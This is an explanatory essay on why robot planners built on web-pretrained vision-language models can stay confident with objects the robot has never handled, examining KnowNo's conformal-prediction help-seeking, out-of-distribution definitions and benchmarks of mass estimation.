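# Internet-scale pretraining and why physically unfamiliar situations look familiar to robot planners

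## Recognising an object and having handled it

Robot planners built on foundation models choose a robot's next step using patterns learned from text and images on the web. With such a planner, a household robot can follow a loose request without a programmer specifying each movement, and can name objects it has never touched. Roboticists also want the robot to notice when a situation is beyond its abilities, and then to stop or ask a person. One safety argument is that these two aims conflict, because a model that recognises nearly everything in a room gives few signs of unfamiliarity, even when the robot is about to handle something for the first time.

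Someone asks a robot to clear a kitchen counter that holds a pan just off the hob, a thin wine glass and a bottle of drain cleaner. Its planner names all three correctly and can produce sentences about hot pans, breakable glasses and chemicals that burn skin, but the robot has never handled any of them. Should it start clearing or ask first?

### The parts of the robot

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on very broad data, mostly text and images from the web, and then adapt to many tasks. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the older practice in robot learning, where a team trained a model on a limited dataset gathered for one task. The most relevant type here is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of the counter, a VLM can list what is on it.

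Text can't move a robot by itself, so many designs divide the work between a planner and a policy. The planner chooses the next step, usually in words, such as "pick up the wine glass". The policy turns that step into motor commands that set where the arm goes and how far the gripper closes. Google DeepMind builds its robots this way, using Gemini Robotics ER 2 as the planner, which Hansen and Xu (2026) presented in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. According to Infobae's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026), ER 2 observes the surroundings, works out the steps, coordinates with a second model that carries them out, and tracks progress until the task is done. At the launch in July, the second model was Gemini Robotics 2. Parada (2026) announced its successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November.

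The second model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM trained further on robot data so that it outputs motor commands. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *RT-2*. They divided each continuous dimension of the arm's movement into 256 steps, so that eight whole numbers describe one action, and the model outputs those numbers as text. One variant of RT-2 first writes a short plan in English and then the numbers, so a single model is both planner and policy.

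### Two kinds of familiarity

RT-2 was trained on data from 13 robots that worked for 17 months in an office kitchen, and on web data consisting of captions, questions about pictures, and pages mixing images with text. On tasks that the robot data covered, it did about as well as RT-1, a far smaller model trained on the same robot data. It succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems with objects, backgrounds and rooms that the robot data lacked. Yet Brohan and colleagues report that the robot learned no new motions from the web data, but used the movements in its robot data on a wider range of things.

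A robot can be familiar with a wine glass in two ways. It has *semantic familiarity* if its model recognises the glass and can describe its use. The second kind depends on interaction data, which are recordings of a robot acting on objects, including what it sensed and what happened. The robot has *interaction familiarity* if its interaction data includes handling a similar object in a similar state, so a robot whose data covers only cold pans has no interaction familiarity with a hot one.

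A factory arm may have placed the same bracket ten thousand times with no model on board that could name it. This section concerns the opposite case, in which a robot can recognise an object but has not learned to handle it. RT-2 has already failed in this way. *Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) reports that the model correctly identified a pen and a banana and moved the arm towards them, but could not cope with the pen rolling or the banana's centre of mass shifting.

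Chen and colleagues' test for telling the two apart keeps the meaning of a task fixed and changes physical conditions such as mass or friction. If success now requires a different action, the ability to find that action is a physical one. "Pick up the bottle" means the same thing whether the bottle of drain cleaner is full or nearly empty, but the right grip may differ. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes visual pretraining, which supplies reusable representations, from demonstrations, simulated interaction and feedback from real execution, which supply the experience from which robots learn physical behaviour. Most foundation models have had only visual pretraining, since developers pretrain them on internet data, which, as *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) points out, does not come from physical interaction.

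### How a robot decides to ask

A robot that never asked for help would be dangerous around something like drain cleaner, but it would be useless if it always asked. Designers therefore use a score and a threshold to decide when it should ask. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) separates two kinds of score. The first is confidence, which is the model's rating of its own answer, and a low rating is a reason to hold back. The second is a novelty signal, which should rise when an input is unlike earlier data. Either can make the robot stop, switch to a safer fallback or call a person.

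*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a planner's confidence to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The planner writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It scores each option using the language model's probabilities and drops those below a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise a person chooses. Ren and colleagues set the threshold using 400 example scenarios and conformal prediction, a method that takes labelled examples and finds a cut-off at which the remaining options include the right one at a chosen rate.

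Under this rule, if "put the wine glass in the cupboard" is the only step left, a robot at a kitchen counter reaches for the glass even if it has never held a wine glass before.

Other systems attach the same kind of decision to the policy. *INSIGHT* (2025) feeds the probabilities that a VLA assigns to its action numbers into a small extra model trained to predict when the robot needs help. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) measures novelty instead, by comparing the robot's current observations with those in its own data, and asks an expert for guidance when the match is poor.

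### Novel compared with what

The wine glass is novel only relative to a reference set, the data against which someone judges it. Roboticists call an input unlike that data out-of-distribution (OOD), but Sinha and colleagues found no generally agreed definition of the term, and much of the literature leaves the reference set implicit. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) gives the usual formulation, that conditions at test time differ from the training distribution. That was clear enough when a robot had one training set, but a robot that uses a foundation model has at least two, and often a further set of examples used to set the threshold for classifying an input as OOD.

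| Reference set | An example | The wine glass, judged against it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining data | The captions and picture questions behind RT-2 | Familiar |
| The robot's interaction data | Demonstrations from 13 robots in an office kitchen, also behind RT-2 | Novel, if no robot handled such a glass |
| Examples used to set a threshold | The 400 scenarios in KnowNo | Depends on whether anyone included one |

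Chen and colleagues observe that researchers typically call an object OOD when it is missing from the robot demonstrations, without checking the VLM's pretraining data. RT-2's "unseen" objects were missing from its demonstrations but may well have appeared in its web data, so its success with them is weak evidence of how it would handle something new to both datasets. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues want researchers to define OOD against all the data used to train a model.

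Conformal prediction uses example scenarios to set its thresholds, and the success rate it guarantees is an average over new scenarios drawn from the same distribution. The guarantee does not apply to any single scene, such as one with a hot pan. If hot pans lie outside that distribution, even the average guarantee does not cover them. Firoozi and colleagues note that KnowNo handles a change of setting by collecting new examples from the environments and tasks where the robot will work. These examples help only if they include the hazard.

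### The argument and what would count against it

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Web data covers nearly every household object.
2. Because the model recognises the objects, its confidence stays high and its novelty scores stay low.
3. Neither number depends on what the robot has handled.
4. Those numbers trigger the robot's requests for help.
5. So the robot acts without asking, even when it handles an object for the first time.

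Coverage (premise 1) looks like the safest of these premises, and it would fail if VLMs regularly misnamed ordinary kitchen objects. But web data might cover every object and still miss the situation. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pan on a sofa, which a model can fail to recognise if it has learned to identify cookware partly by the kitchen behind it. If hot pans and half-open bottles are rare in the data, or look just like cold pans and closed bottles, then "covers nearly every household object" is true of the types of object but is little evidence that the data covers the scene. Direct tests are scarce because, as Chen and colleagues complain, current evaluations do not control for what was in a model's pretraining data.

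Premise 2 is too strong if it means that recognition always produces confidence. In the opening example from Ren and colleagues, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when two bowls, one plastic and one metal, stand on the counter. Both are familiar, but KnowNo should still ask, because the request does not specify which bowl the person means. The argument needs only the narrower claim that recognition removes the doubt that comes from unfamiliarity and leaves the doubt that comes from ambiguous instructions. In summarising their tests, Ren and colleagues list ambiguities about places, numbers, people's preferences and sentences whose meaning depends on common sense, but not lack of practice with the object. Evidence against even the narrower claim would be a planner whose confidence falls *because* it recognises drain cleaner and can draw on text about burns, or a detector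 that gives a high novelty score to an object common on the web and absent from the robot's data.

The cleanest test of premise 3 would use two robots with the same foundation model, only one of them trained on data that includes wine glasses. If the other robot's warning number were reliably worse when a glass appeared, the number would depend on handling after all. Some existing designs make that plausible. *Adapting by Analogy* makes its comparison with the robot's own observations, so it uses robot data directly. The probabilities in *INSIGHT* come from a VLA and might partly reflect its robot training.

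A more complicated case is R2-VLA, the system that Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. At each step it retrieves similar expert demonstrations from a stored buffer, and the VLA proposes an action with those demonstrations as context. A separate predictor then estimates how far that action would differ from an expert's. Write this estimate as *û* and the threshold as *λ*. The rule is:

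- if *û* ≤ *λ*, the robot acts;
- if *û* > *λ*, it asks, and carries out the expert's action instead.

The predictor learns from recorded expert actions, so robot data affects the number it produces. In tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, R2-VLA raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over a retrieval method that never requests expert help. Part of that gain comes from the expert, who supplies the action whenever the robot asks.

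But Liu and colleagues designed the estimate to track error and deliberately not unfamiliarity. They want it to stay low when retrieval finds nothing relevant but the VLA can still produce the correct action from pretraining. This calls into question an unstated assumption in the numbered argument, that a robot ought to ask for help when it handles something for the first time. Perhaps a robot that has carried many bottles can carry drain cleaner without help. Whether the estimate is safe to rely on depends on what the engineers count as failure. If success means only that the bottle reaches the right shelf, a robot that splashes a little drain cleaner on the way has succeeded.

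KnowNo satisfies premise 4 by construction, since the robot asks for help exactly when the number of remaining options is not one. In other robots, a temperature sensor in the gripper, a fixed rule against touching chemicals or a person watching a screen could each halt the robot while its confidence stayed high. Sinha and colleagues ask, as an open research question, whether a monitor could use all of a robot's sensors to predict poor performance before a failure occurs. Infobae reports that Google describes its safety approach for Gemini Robotics 2 as multilayered, which suggests that it does not rely on a single score, though the description is too general to show which layer would stop a robot reaching for a hot pan. Settling whether premise 4 holds for a working robot would require a full list of the conditions under which it stops.

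Another possible safeguard is the model's ability to recognise that a request is unsafe or impossible. VLMs can do this to some extent, but Chen and colleagues warn that further training on robot actions may erode the ability, and that current benchmarks would not reveal the loss because they contain no such requests.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the people who chose the examples for setting the confidence threshold included no scenes, or too few to matter, in which a confident planner was wrong about a hot pan. Enough such scenes would have raised the threshold, and the robot might then have asked despite its high confidence score.

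## What web data teaches about objects, and what it leaves out

Counting the images of each kind of object can settle part of premise 1, the claim that web data covers nearly every household object. LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned web images, contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). A dataset of that size could still contain millions of images of cups and almost none of trivets.

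### How often an object appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, made that count for 4,029 concepts. They took the concepts from 27 test sets for image models, which cover everyday nouns, bird species, car models and aircraft. For each concept, they searched the captions for the word, ran an image-tagging model to find pictures of the thing, and counted only the image-text pairs found by both searches. Over two-thirds of the concepts they plotted hardly appeared, relative to the size of the datasets.

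They then compared the counts with the accuracy of CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*f*)

Here *f* is the number of matching pairs, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. Each tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a colander helps about as much as going from 10 to 100. The trend persisted when the team removed the 50 million training samples most similar to the test images, and also in models trained only on synthetic images and captions. Average accuracies for two of the models look like this:

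| Matching pairs for the concept | Small model, 3 million training pairs | Larger model, 400 million training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 13.9% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 20.2% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 32.9% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44.3% | 76.7% |

The larger model scored a surprising 60% on concepts with no matches. This may be partly because the counting method misses examples, as Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the model never saw an example of the concept.

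Ordinary household objects such as cups, chairs, hammers, laptops and cucumbers are among the most frequent concepts in these counts. The team built a test called Let It Wag! from the 290 rarest, which include eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 75.5% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and 45.3% on the rare concepts, a gap of 30 points. The best performer on the rare concepts scored 71.9% on them and 83.4% on ImageNet, a gap of under 12 points. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current VLMs may have narrowed the gap further.

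Rare concepts have remained a problem for VLM developers. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same uneven distribution in raw web data. It also reports an experiment in which capping the number of examples for each common species improved recognition of rare species. *From Head to Tail* (2025) found that most failures of LLaVA 1.5, an open VLM, involved uncommon entities. That study ranked entities by their frequency in the model's instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach it to answer questions, so it is only indirect evidence about web pretraining.

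Premise 1 therefore looks sound for types of object such as a pan, a wine glass or a bottle of cleaner. It is less likely to hold for specialist equipment. Udandarao and colleagues also counted concepts one at a time, so their figures don't cover combinations such as a hot pan.

Captions often lack that kind of detail because people leave out what seems obvious or irrelevant. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call this *reporting bias*. Someone captioning a photo of a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall. The team searched LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned images, for words that express position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the pictures showed what the words described. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation and 0.2% a relation in time, while 3.2% contain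 the word "black".

More data of the same kind did not fix this. Open models scored an average of 54 points below people in tests of the four skills, and Kamath and colleagues conclude from the trend that CLIP would need an intractable amount of data or number of parameters to catch up. By contrast, they say, scaling has worked well for recognition. So a dataset can be large enough to teach a model what a pan is and still contain few of the facts that captions omit.

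Kamath and colleagues did not test physical properties, but it is fairly natural to infer that the same habit affects them, since few people would caption a photograph "a pan at room temperature". When the team gave annotators careful instructions, the annotators supplied the missing descriptions, and models trained on them improved. This remedy may work poorly for physical properties, because an annotator can count the cups in a photograph but can't feel whether a pan in it is hot.

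### Captions in billions, robot data in hours

Robot interaction datasets are much smaller than web datasets, although the two are hard to compare directly because developers count web data in image-text pairs and robot data in hours or demonstrations. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) used a private dataset with "thousands of hours" of demonstrations, which people recorded by remotely operating two-armed ALOHA 2 robots.

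We can roughly convert hours of recording to images by taking one image from each second. At that rate, 1,000 hours gives 3.6 million images, and matching LAION-5B would take about 1.6 million hours. If RT-2's 13 robots had recorded day and night for all 17 months, which they surely did not, they would have produced about 160,000 hours, or 580 million images, which is still only a tenth of LAION-5B.

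The choice of one image per second is arbitrary. At 30 images per second, 54,000 hours would provide as many images as the web dataset, but most would be nearly identical to the images before and after them. A count of the different objects handled and their states would be more informative than either figure. For the hot pan, the relevant number is how many demonstrations involve hot cookware, which can't be determined from the total hours.

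Captioned images also lack motor commands. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, report an argument by Goldberg that robotics cannot obtain observations paired with action commands on anything like the scale of internet text and images. Goldberg adds that useful robot data will accumulate only once robots work reliably enough to be deployed, and that making them that reliable will take conventional engineering as well as learning.

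### The semantic sufficiency assumption

Chen and colleagues turn this difference in data into a claim about what a policy can know. They write the policy's choice of action as

*a*ₜ ~ π(*a*ₜ | *z*ˢᵉᵐ, *z*ᵖʰʸˢ)

where *a*ₜ is the action at time *t* and π gives the probability of each possible action. The term *z*ˢᵉᵐ is the semantic context, which the VLM extracts from the camera image and the instruction. It covers what the objects are, how they are arranged and what the task is meant to achieve. The term *z*ᵖʰʸˢ is the physical context, such as mass, friction and the shape of the contact between gripper and object. What they call the *semantic sufficiency assumption* is

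π(*a*ₜ | *z*ˢᵉᵐ, *z*ᵖʰʸˢ) ≈ π(*a*ₜ | *z*ˢᵉᵐ)

If a robot knows that the object in front of it is a sponge and that it should move it, learning the sponge's mass or friction would probably barely change its action. With a bottle of drain cleaner, learning the mass would change the action, because the right grip depends on how full the bottle is.

Few developers state this assumption outright. Chen and colleagues attribute it to them, arguing that claims that web knowledge improves robot control depend on it. They also argue that the usual measure, the share of tasks completed, can't test the assumption. A robot may succeed because it understood the instruction, because it coped with the physics, or because the test resembled its training. When a robot succeeds with an object that may have appeared in its model's pretraining data, no one can tell how much of the success came from web data,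 from robot data, or from the two together.

One proposed test uses properties that people can describe but a camera can't detect. An experimenter asks for "the heavier cup" and separately scores whether the robot chose the correct cup and whether it then lifted the cup properly.

Chen and colleagues go further and claim that semantic context learned from static images and text cannot encode physical context, "regardless of model scale or data volume". They argue that two objects can look identical but behave differently, and that static image-text data doesn't record what happens when someone pushes, lifts or squeezes an object.

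The first reason is correct, but it has more to do with the photograph than with the model's training. Even a robot with ten years of practice couldn't tell from a photograph whether an opaque bottle was full or empty, and would have to lift it to find out.

The second reason is too strong, because text often includes measurements that someone else made. *PhysVGGT* (2026) describes a model that estimates physical properties from one image. The model was trained on 8,213 household objects from an Amazon product catalogue, which lists a weight for 7,326 of them. Someone had to weigh those objects, but a model can learn from the listings without touching the products.

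A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates what such data can teach from what it can't. Let *m* be an object's mass and *x* its image. Then

Var(*m*) = Var(E[*m* | *x*]) + E[Var(*m* | *x*)]

The first term on the right is the variation in mass between things that look different, such as a teaspoon and a casserole dish, which a model can learn from catalogues and captions. The second term is the variation in mass among things that look the same, such as full and empty cans. No amount of training data can remove this variation while the image is the only input. Chen and colleagues' claim is therefore true of the second term but not the first.

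The same split between facts about categories and facts about individual objects applies to other properties. Text and video record many times that glass breaks, but no web page records whether the glass in front of a robot now has a crack too fine for the camera to resolve. Domae and colleagues suggest that models trained on video may come closer to what a robot needs, because video shows objects changing over time. A clip of a glass shattering shows the consequence of an action, but it usually doesn't give the force that broke the glass, and it won't reveal a crack in a different one.

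### Judging mass by eye

Benchmarks of mass estimation show how large the learnable part is. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, filmed about 300 everyday objects from all sides and weighed nearly all of them on a digital scale, using manufacturers' figures where weighing was impractical. The objects ranged from 1 gram to 5 kilograms, with a median of 80 grams, so most were things a robot gripper could lift. The score for each estimate is

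min(*m* / *m̂*, *m̂* / *m*)

where *m* is the true mass and *m̂* the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of half or double the true mass scores 0.5.

Given only the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.721 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778. For a 100-gram object, a score of 0.778 corresponds to an estimate of about 78 or 129 grams. That is accurate enough to choose a sensible starting grip for many objects, and it suggests that image-text training data contains some information about mass.

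The researchers then added visual aids. Marking the object's dimensions on the picture raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.754, and drawing a box around the object raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.806. A third aid, an AI-generated picture of the object cut open, raised both models' scores slightly, even though the image generator had no view of the inside. The picture presumably helped by showing what such objects usually contain.

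One of the failures is directly relevant to the wine glass. The system measured size with a laser depth sensor, whose light can pass through transparent objects, so it overestimated the distance to glass and got the scale wrong. Yokomizo and colleagues also point out that the first estimate matters because the robot has to choose its initial force before contact, when a force sensor can't yet correct the grip, and too much force can damage the object.

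Estimates get much worse when an object is not in its typical state. In *PhysCaP*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM to estimate the mass of five objects weighing between 13 and 963 grams. One was an empty drinks can, and the model greatly overestimated its mass. The researchers also tried giving the model more information, including torque readings from the robot's joints as it held the object.

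| Basis of the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| VLM, image only | 151.5 g |
| VLM, image and torque | 193.0 g |
| VLM, image and object's name | 217.4 g |
| VLM, image, torque and name | 134.5 g |
| Formula applied to the robot's torque readings | 38.1 g |

None of the additions significantly improved on the image alone. The last row comes from a simple procedure in which the arm makes the same 15-centimetre lift with and without the object and records the difference in torque, Δτ. The estimate is then

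*m̂* = *J* · Δτ / (*g* |*J*|²)

where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *J* describes how a vertical force at the gripper spreads across the joints. The information was in the torque readings all along, and the VLM could not turn it into a mass. With only five objects the averages could shift a good deal on another set. Still, the empty can and the lightest full one in the team's sorting task differed by 193 grams, so errors of 134 to 217 grams would make them hard to tell apart.

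Lin and colleagues also tested three VLAs in simulation. The robot had to find the one empty cup among four that looked the same, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. OpenVLA succeeded in none of its 50 trials, π0.5 in 4% and MolmoAct2 in 23%, while the team's own system, PhysCaP, reached 78%. The comparison favours PhysCaP, because it received a cup's true mass from the simulator after lifting it and the VLAs had no such tool. The result does show that VLAs with broad web pretraining did not find a way to get the missing fact on their own.

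Web knowledge was still useful in PhysCaP. Its planner is a VLM instructed to identify what the picture leaves unknown, and a second VLM call ranks the objects worth checking. On a real table with two sealed cans and two open ones, the system weighed only the open pair, because a sealed can is unlikely to be empty. When looking for a ripe avocado, it skipped the green ones because they were unlikely to be ripe. So a planner that recognises everything in view can also recognise that a photograph is not enough, which counts against the argument that recognition keeps a robot from seeking more information. However, the prompt helped the system considerably. Lin and colleagues told it in advance that any can under 100 grams counts as empty, which is close to telling it to weigh the cans.

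There is less evidence on other properties. *PhysVGGT* evaluates friction and Shore hardness, a standard measure of how well a material resists denting, on a benchmark of only 13 real scenes. Fragility has received even less attention. Gao and colleagues list changes in fragility, mass and friction as ones that a robot can't observe but that call for different behaviour. Only two of the 15 earlier benchmarks, datasets and robot policies they compare varied any hidden property of an object, and Gao and colleagues' own trials varied none.

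### What a robot gains from web pretraining

Web pretraining helped RT-2 with new objects but not with new movements. Brohan and colleagues attributed this limit to the robot data and wanted more demonstrations. Chen and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but unproven, because RT-2 would have failed with the pen and the banana in the same way if semantic knowledge were not enough to choose an action.

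Both explanations imply that handling skill has to come from somewhere other than captions, but they suggest different remedies. If the robot data is too narrow, more of it should help current VLA designs. If the design is at fault, a robot may need a separate component that models how objects respond to force, the approach Chen and colleagues favour.

Gao and colleagues tested how far web knowledge carries over to a robot's behaviour. Their taxonomy, ★-Gen, classifies every change to a task by what it affects. A visual change alters the image, a semantic change alters the instruction, and a behavioural change alters the movements required. Some changes fall into more than one category. Replacing "put carrot on plate" with "put the orange object on the plate" is purely semantic, because the scene and the correct movement stay the same.

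Three VLAs were tested in 885 trials on four basic tasks and 55 variations of them. Semantic generalisation was mostly weak, even though each model contains a language model trained on web text. This is surprising because a language model on its own could easily work out which object on the table is orange.

Follow-up comparisons looked for the cause:

- Replacing a language model of 0.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised success on semantic changes from 18% to 35%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.104).
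- Training on questions about pictures alongside the robot data raised success on visual changes from 30% to 45%. On semantic changes it went only from 38% to 42%, and understanding of object properties got worse.
- Training on a larger and more varied collection of robot data raised success on changes that were both visual and behavioural, such as moving an object, from 22% to 48%.

The first result is weaker evidence against large language models than it sounds, because success nearly doubled and a comparison over so few conditions could easily miss a real effect. The two language models also came from different families. The third result is the clearest, and it favours robot data.

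Not every model shares this weakness, either. In a second study of 390 trials on the two-armed robots, Gemini Robotics On-Device, a private Google DeepMind model, consistently beat the two alternatives. It handled instructions translated into another language, while the others failed almost completely. Gao and colleagues suspect that its stronger VLM backbone and other design improvements both helped, but they could not separate the effects.

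These findings complicate the argument from web coverage. Premise 1 is about the data used to train a VLA's backbone, but the robot acts on what remains usable after training on robot data. If a VLA can't connect "the orange object" with a carrot, then less is familiar to it in practice than its web data would suggest. Its confidence might then drop in unfamiliar situations, as a designer would want. But Gao and colleagues measured success, not confidence, so their results are equally compatible with a model that fails to use its web knowledge and stays confident anyway.

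A robot with a separate planner avoids much of this problem. Training the policy on robot data leaves the planner unchanged, so its VLM keeps its broad knowledge of objects. Gao and colleagues suggest that semantic generalisation in the policy matters less when another model gives it a limited set of instructions. The argument is also strongest for this kind of robot, because the model that recognises the drain cleaner does not move the arm.

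## Why a language-model planner stays confident

Premise 2 is that recognising objects keeps a planner's confidence high, and premise 3 is that this confidence does not depend on what the robot has handled. The help-seeking system KnowNo is a good case for checking both, because Ren and colleagues published its prompts and formulas.

### From an instruction to a score

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. The obvious way to score a plan such as "put the pan in the rack" is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens:

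*p*(*y*) = *p*(σ₁) · *p*(σ₂ | σ₁) · … · *p*(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

Here *y* is the plan and σ₁ to σₖ are its tokens. Each factor is at most 1, so a long plan usually scores lower than a short one, however sensible it is. When Ren and colleagues tried this score in simulation, on instructions that left a number vague ("a few blocks"), the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time with KnowNo's own score.

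KnowNo removes the length problem by turning the decision into a multiple-choice question. The first prompt gives the planner a list of the objects in view, the person's instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenes. The planner writes four candidate steps, and the system shuffles them together with "an option not listed here" and labels the five options A to E. The system then uses a second prompt to have the planner pick the correct option by giving a single letter. The probability of each letter is that option's score, so all the scored answers are the same length.

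The kitchen robot's list of objects is one sentence naming what is on the counter, such as a Coke, a bottled tea and a Pepsi. The language model gets no image of these objects and no information about their weight or temperature.

### Choosing the cut-off

A score of 0.6 is not obviously high or low, since a language model's probabilities may not match how often it is right. Conformal prediction therefore sets the cut-off from *N* example scenarios, in each of which a person has marked the correct option. Write *f*(*x*, *y*) for the score that the model gives option *y* when the prompt is *x*. Each example then has a *nonconformity score*,

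κᵢ = 1 − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

where *y*ᵢ is the correct option. If the model gave the correct option 0.80, κ is 0.20. If it gave the correct option only 0.05, κ is 0.95.

The designer picks a tolerable error rate ε, say 0.15. The system sorts the nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and takes

*q̂* = the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest κ

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 examples, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so *q̂* is the 341st value. In a new scenario, the robot keeps the options in the *prediction set*

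*C*(*x*) = { *y* : *f*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 1 − *q̂* }

and the guarantee is

P(the correct option is in *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new scenario comes from the same distribution as the examples, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands in the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. Since a person chooses when the set has several options, the robot chooses a wrong plan only when the correct option is not in the set.

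KnowNo can meet its target even when the model's scores are inaccurate. GPT-3.5, one of the models Ren and colleagues tried, favoured the letters D and E over A and B. KnowNo still met its 85% target with GPT-3.5, but it would have asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the Google model used in most of the experiments.

The guarantee above holds on average across all the sets of examples the designers might have collected, but a robot has only one set. KnowNo therefore calibrates to a stricter error rate, ε, chosen so that the target holds for 99% of possible sets. With 400 examples and a target of 85%, ε is roughly 0.11. For jobs with several steps, KnowNo gives each example the lowest score of any of its correct steps, so that one cut-off covers the whole sequence.

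### A hot pan with a score of 0.93

In the kitchen counter example, the pan has just come off the hob when the person asks the robot to tidy up. The planner's prompt lists "a pan, a wine glass, a bottle of drain cleaner". Suppose the cut-off 1 − *q̂* is 0.30. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Score | In the prediction set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the pan in the rack | 0.93 | Yes |
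| Put the pan in the sink | 0.03 | No |
| Put the pan in the cupboard | 0.02 | No |
| Put the wine glass in the rack | 0.01 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

One option remains, so the robot reaches for the pan without asking.

The 0.93 measures how "put the pan in the rack" compares with the other four options. The five scores add up to 1, so an option scores high if it is a much better answer than the others, even if it is not a good idea. Three of the options (the rack, the sink and the cupboard) involve gripping the pan. If gripping it is dangerous, the danger applies to all three, and the rack can still score higher than the other two. Doubt about touching the pan at all would show up only as a higher score for the wine glass or the unlisted option.

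Better calibration examples could help, but the designer would need many of them. Examples in which the planner was confidently wrong raise *q̂*, which lowers the cut-off and keeps more options in the set. The robot would ask about this pan only if the cut-off fell to 0.03, which would return the sink to the set. By the plain formula, at least 60 of the 400 examples would need a correct option that the planner had scored at 0.03 or less. Under the stricter calibration, the number is about 44. Adding five scenes with hot pans would therefore barely change the cut-off.

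The guarantee does not prevent this overconfidence either. If hot pans appear in 5% of scenarios and the planner is wrong in every one, it can still meet a target of 85%.

Suppose two robots face this counter, one that has lifted hot pans 5,000 times and one that has never lifted a pan. If both send the same text to the same model, both get 0.93, because the score *f*(*x*, *y*) depends only on the prompt and the options, and neither includes the robot's handling record. The cut-off doesn't reflect that record either, because the labels in the examples mark which step the person wanted, not whether the arm completed it. Premise 3 is therefore true by construction for KnowNo as published. A designer could change that by adding the robot's history to the prompt, training the language model on the robot's logs, or labelling the examples according to what happened when the robot acted.

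The 0.93 was made up, so premise 2 needs evidence, and the simulated experiments give some. The table always held three blocks and three bowls, and Ren and colleagues varied only the wording of the request. When they used an odd word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, the robot asked for help 18% of the time. It asked 69% of the time when they left a position vague, and 79% when they left a number vague. The robot's doubt therefore varied with the wording, even though the objects were familiar and stayed the same. The experiments didn't vary how familiar the objects were, so they can't show how an unfamiliar object would have affected the score.

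High confidence can also come from a language model's bias towards certain phrases. In one kitchen scenario, a person asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer. There were two drawers, and the robot had no information about which one the person wanted. KnowNo kept only the option with the top drawer. The person did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards "top drawer" over "middle drawer".

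### Good plans, failed tasks

Ren and colleagues also ran KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen with drawers, three waste bins, a microwave and a portable stove. The objects included drinks, bags of crisps, fruit, sponges, and two bowls, one metal and one plastic. Some instructions were clear and others were vague. Some could lead to a dangerous action, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave when the request mentioned only "the bowl". The target success rate was 85%.

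KnowNo was tested against two alternatives, Simple Set and No Help. Simple Set adds options in order of score until their combined score passes a chosen level, which was tuned to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans. No Help always carries out the top option.

| Method | Correct plan | Completed task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
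| No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans, with a success rate of 87%, and asked for help less often than Simple Set. But the robot completed only 76% of its tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy, which carried out about 86% of the actions it received. Multiplying 87% by 86% gives 75%, close to the measured figure.

The gap between plan success and task success is 11 or 12 points in every row, whether the robot asked for help in most scenarios or in none. We would expect this if the robot's questions were about which step the person wanted, because picking the right option from a list can't stop the gripper from slipping.

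In another experiment, the gap was only two percentage points. A robot arm with a suction gripper sorted toy food on a table, with 76% correct plans and 74% completed tasks. Its pick-and-place routine failed only once in 50 trials, partly because the people who prepared the toys had stuck clear tape on the doughnut, the waffle and some others to give the suction cup a smooth surface. Without the tape, the arm would presumably have dropped more of them, but the planner would have received the same word, "donut", and produced the same score.

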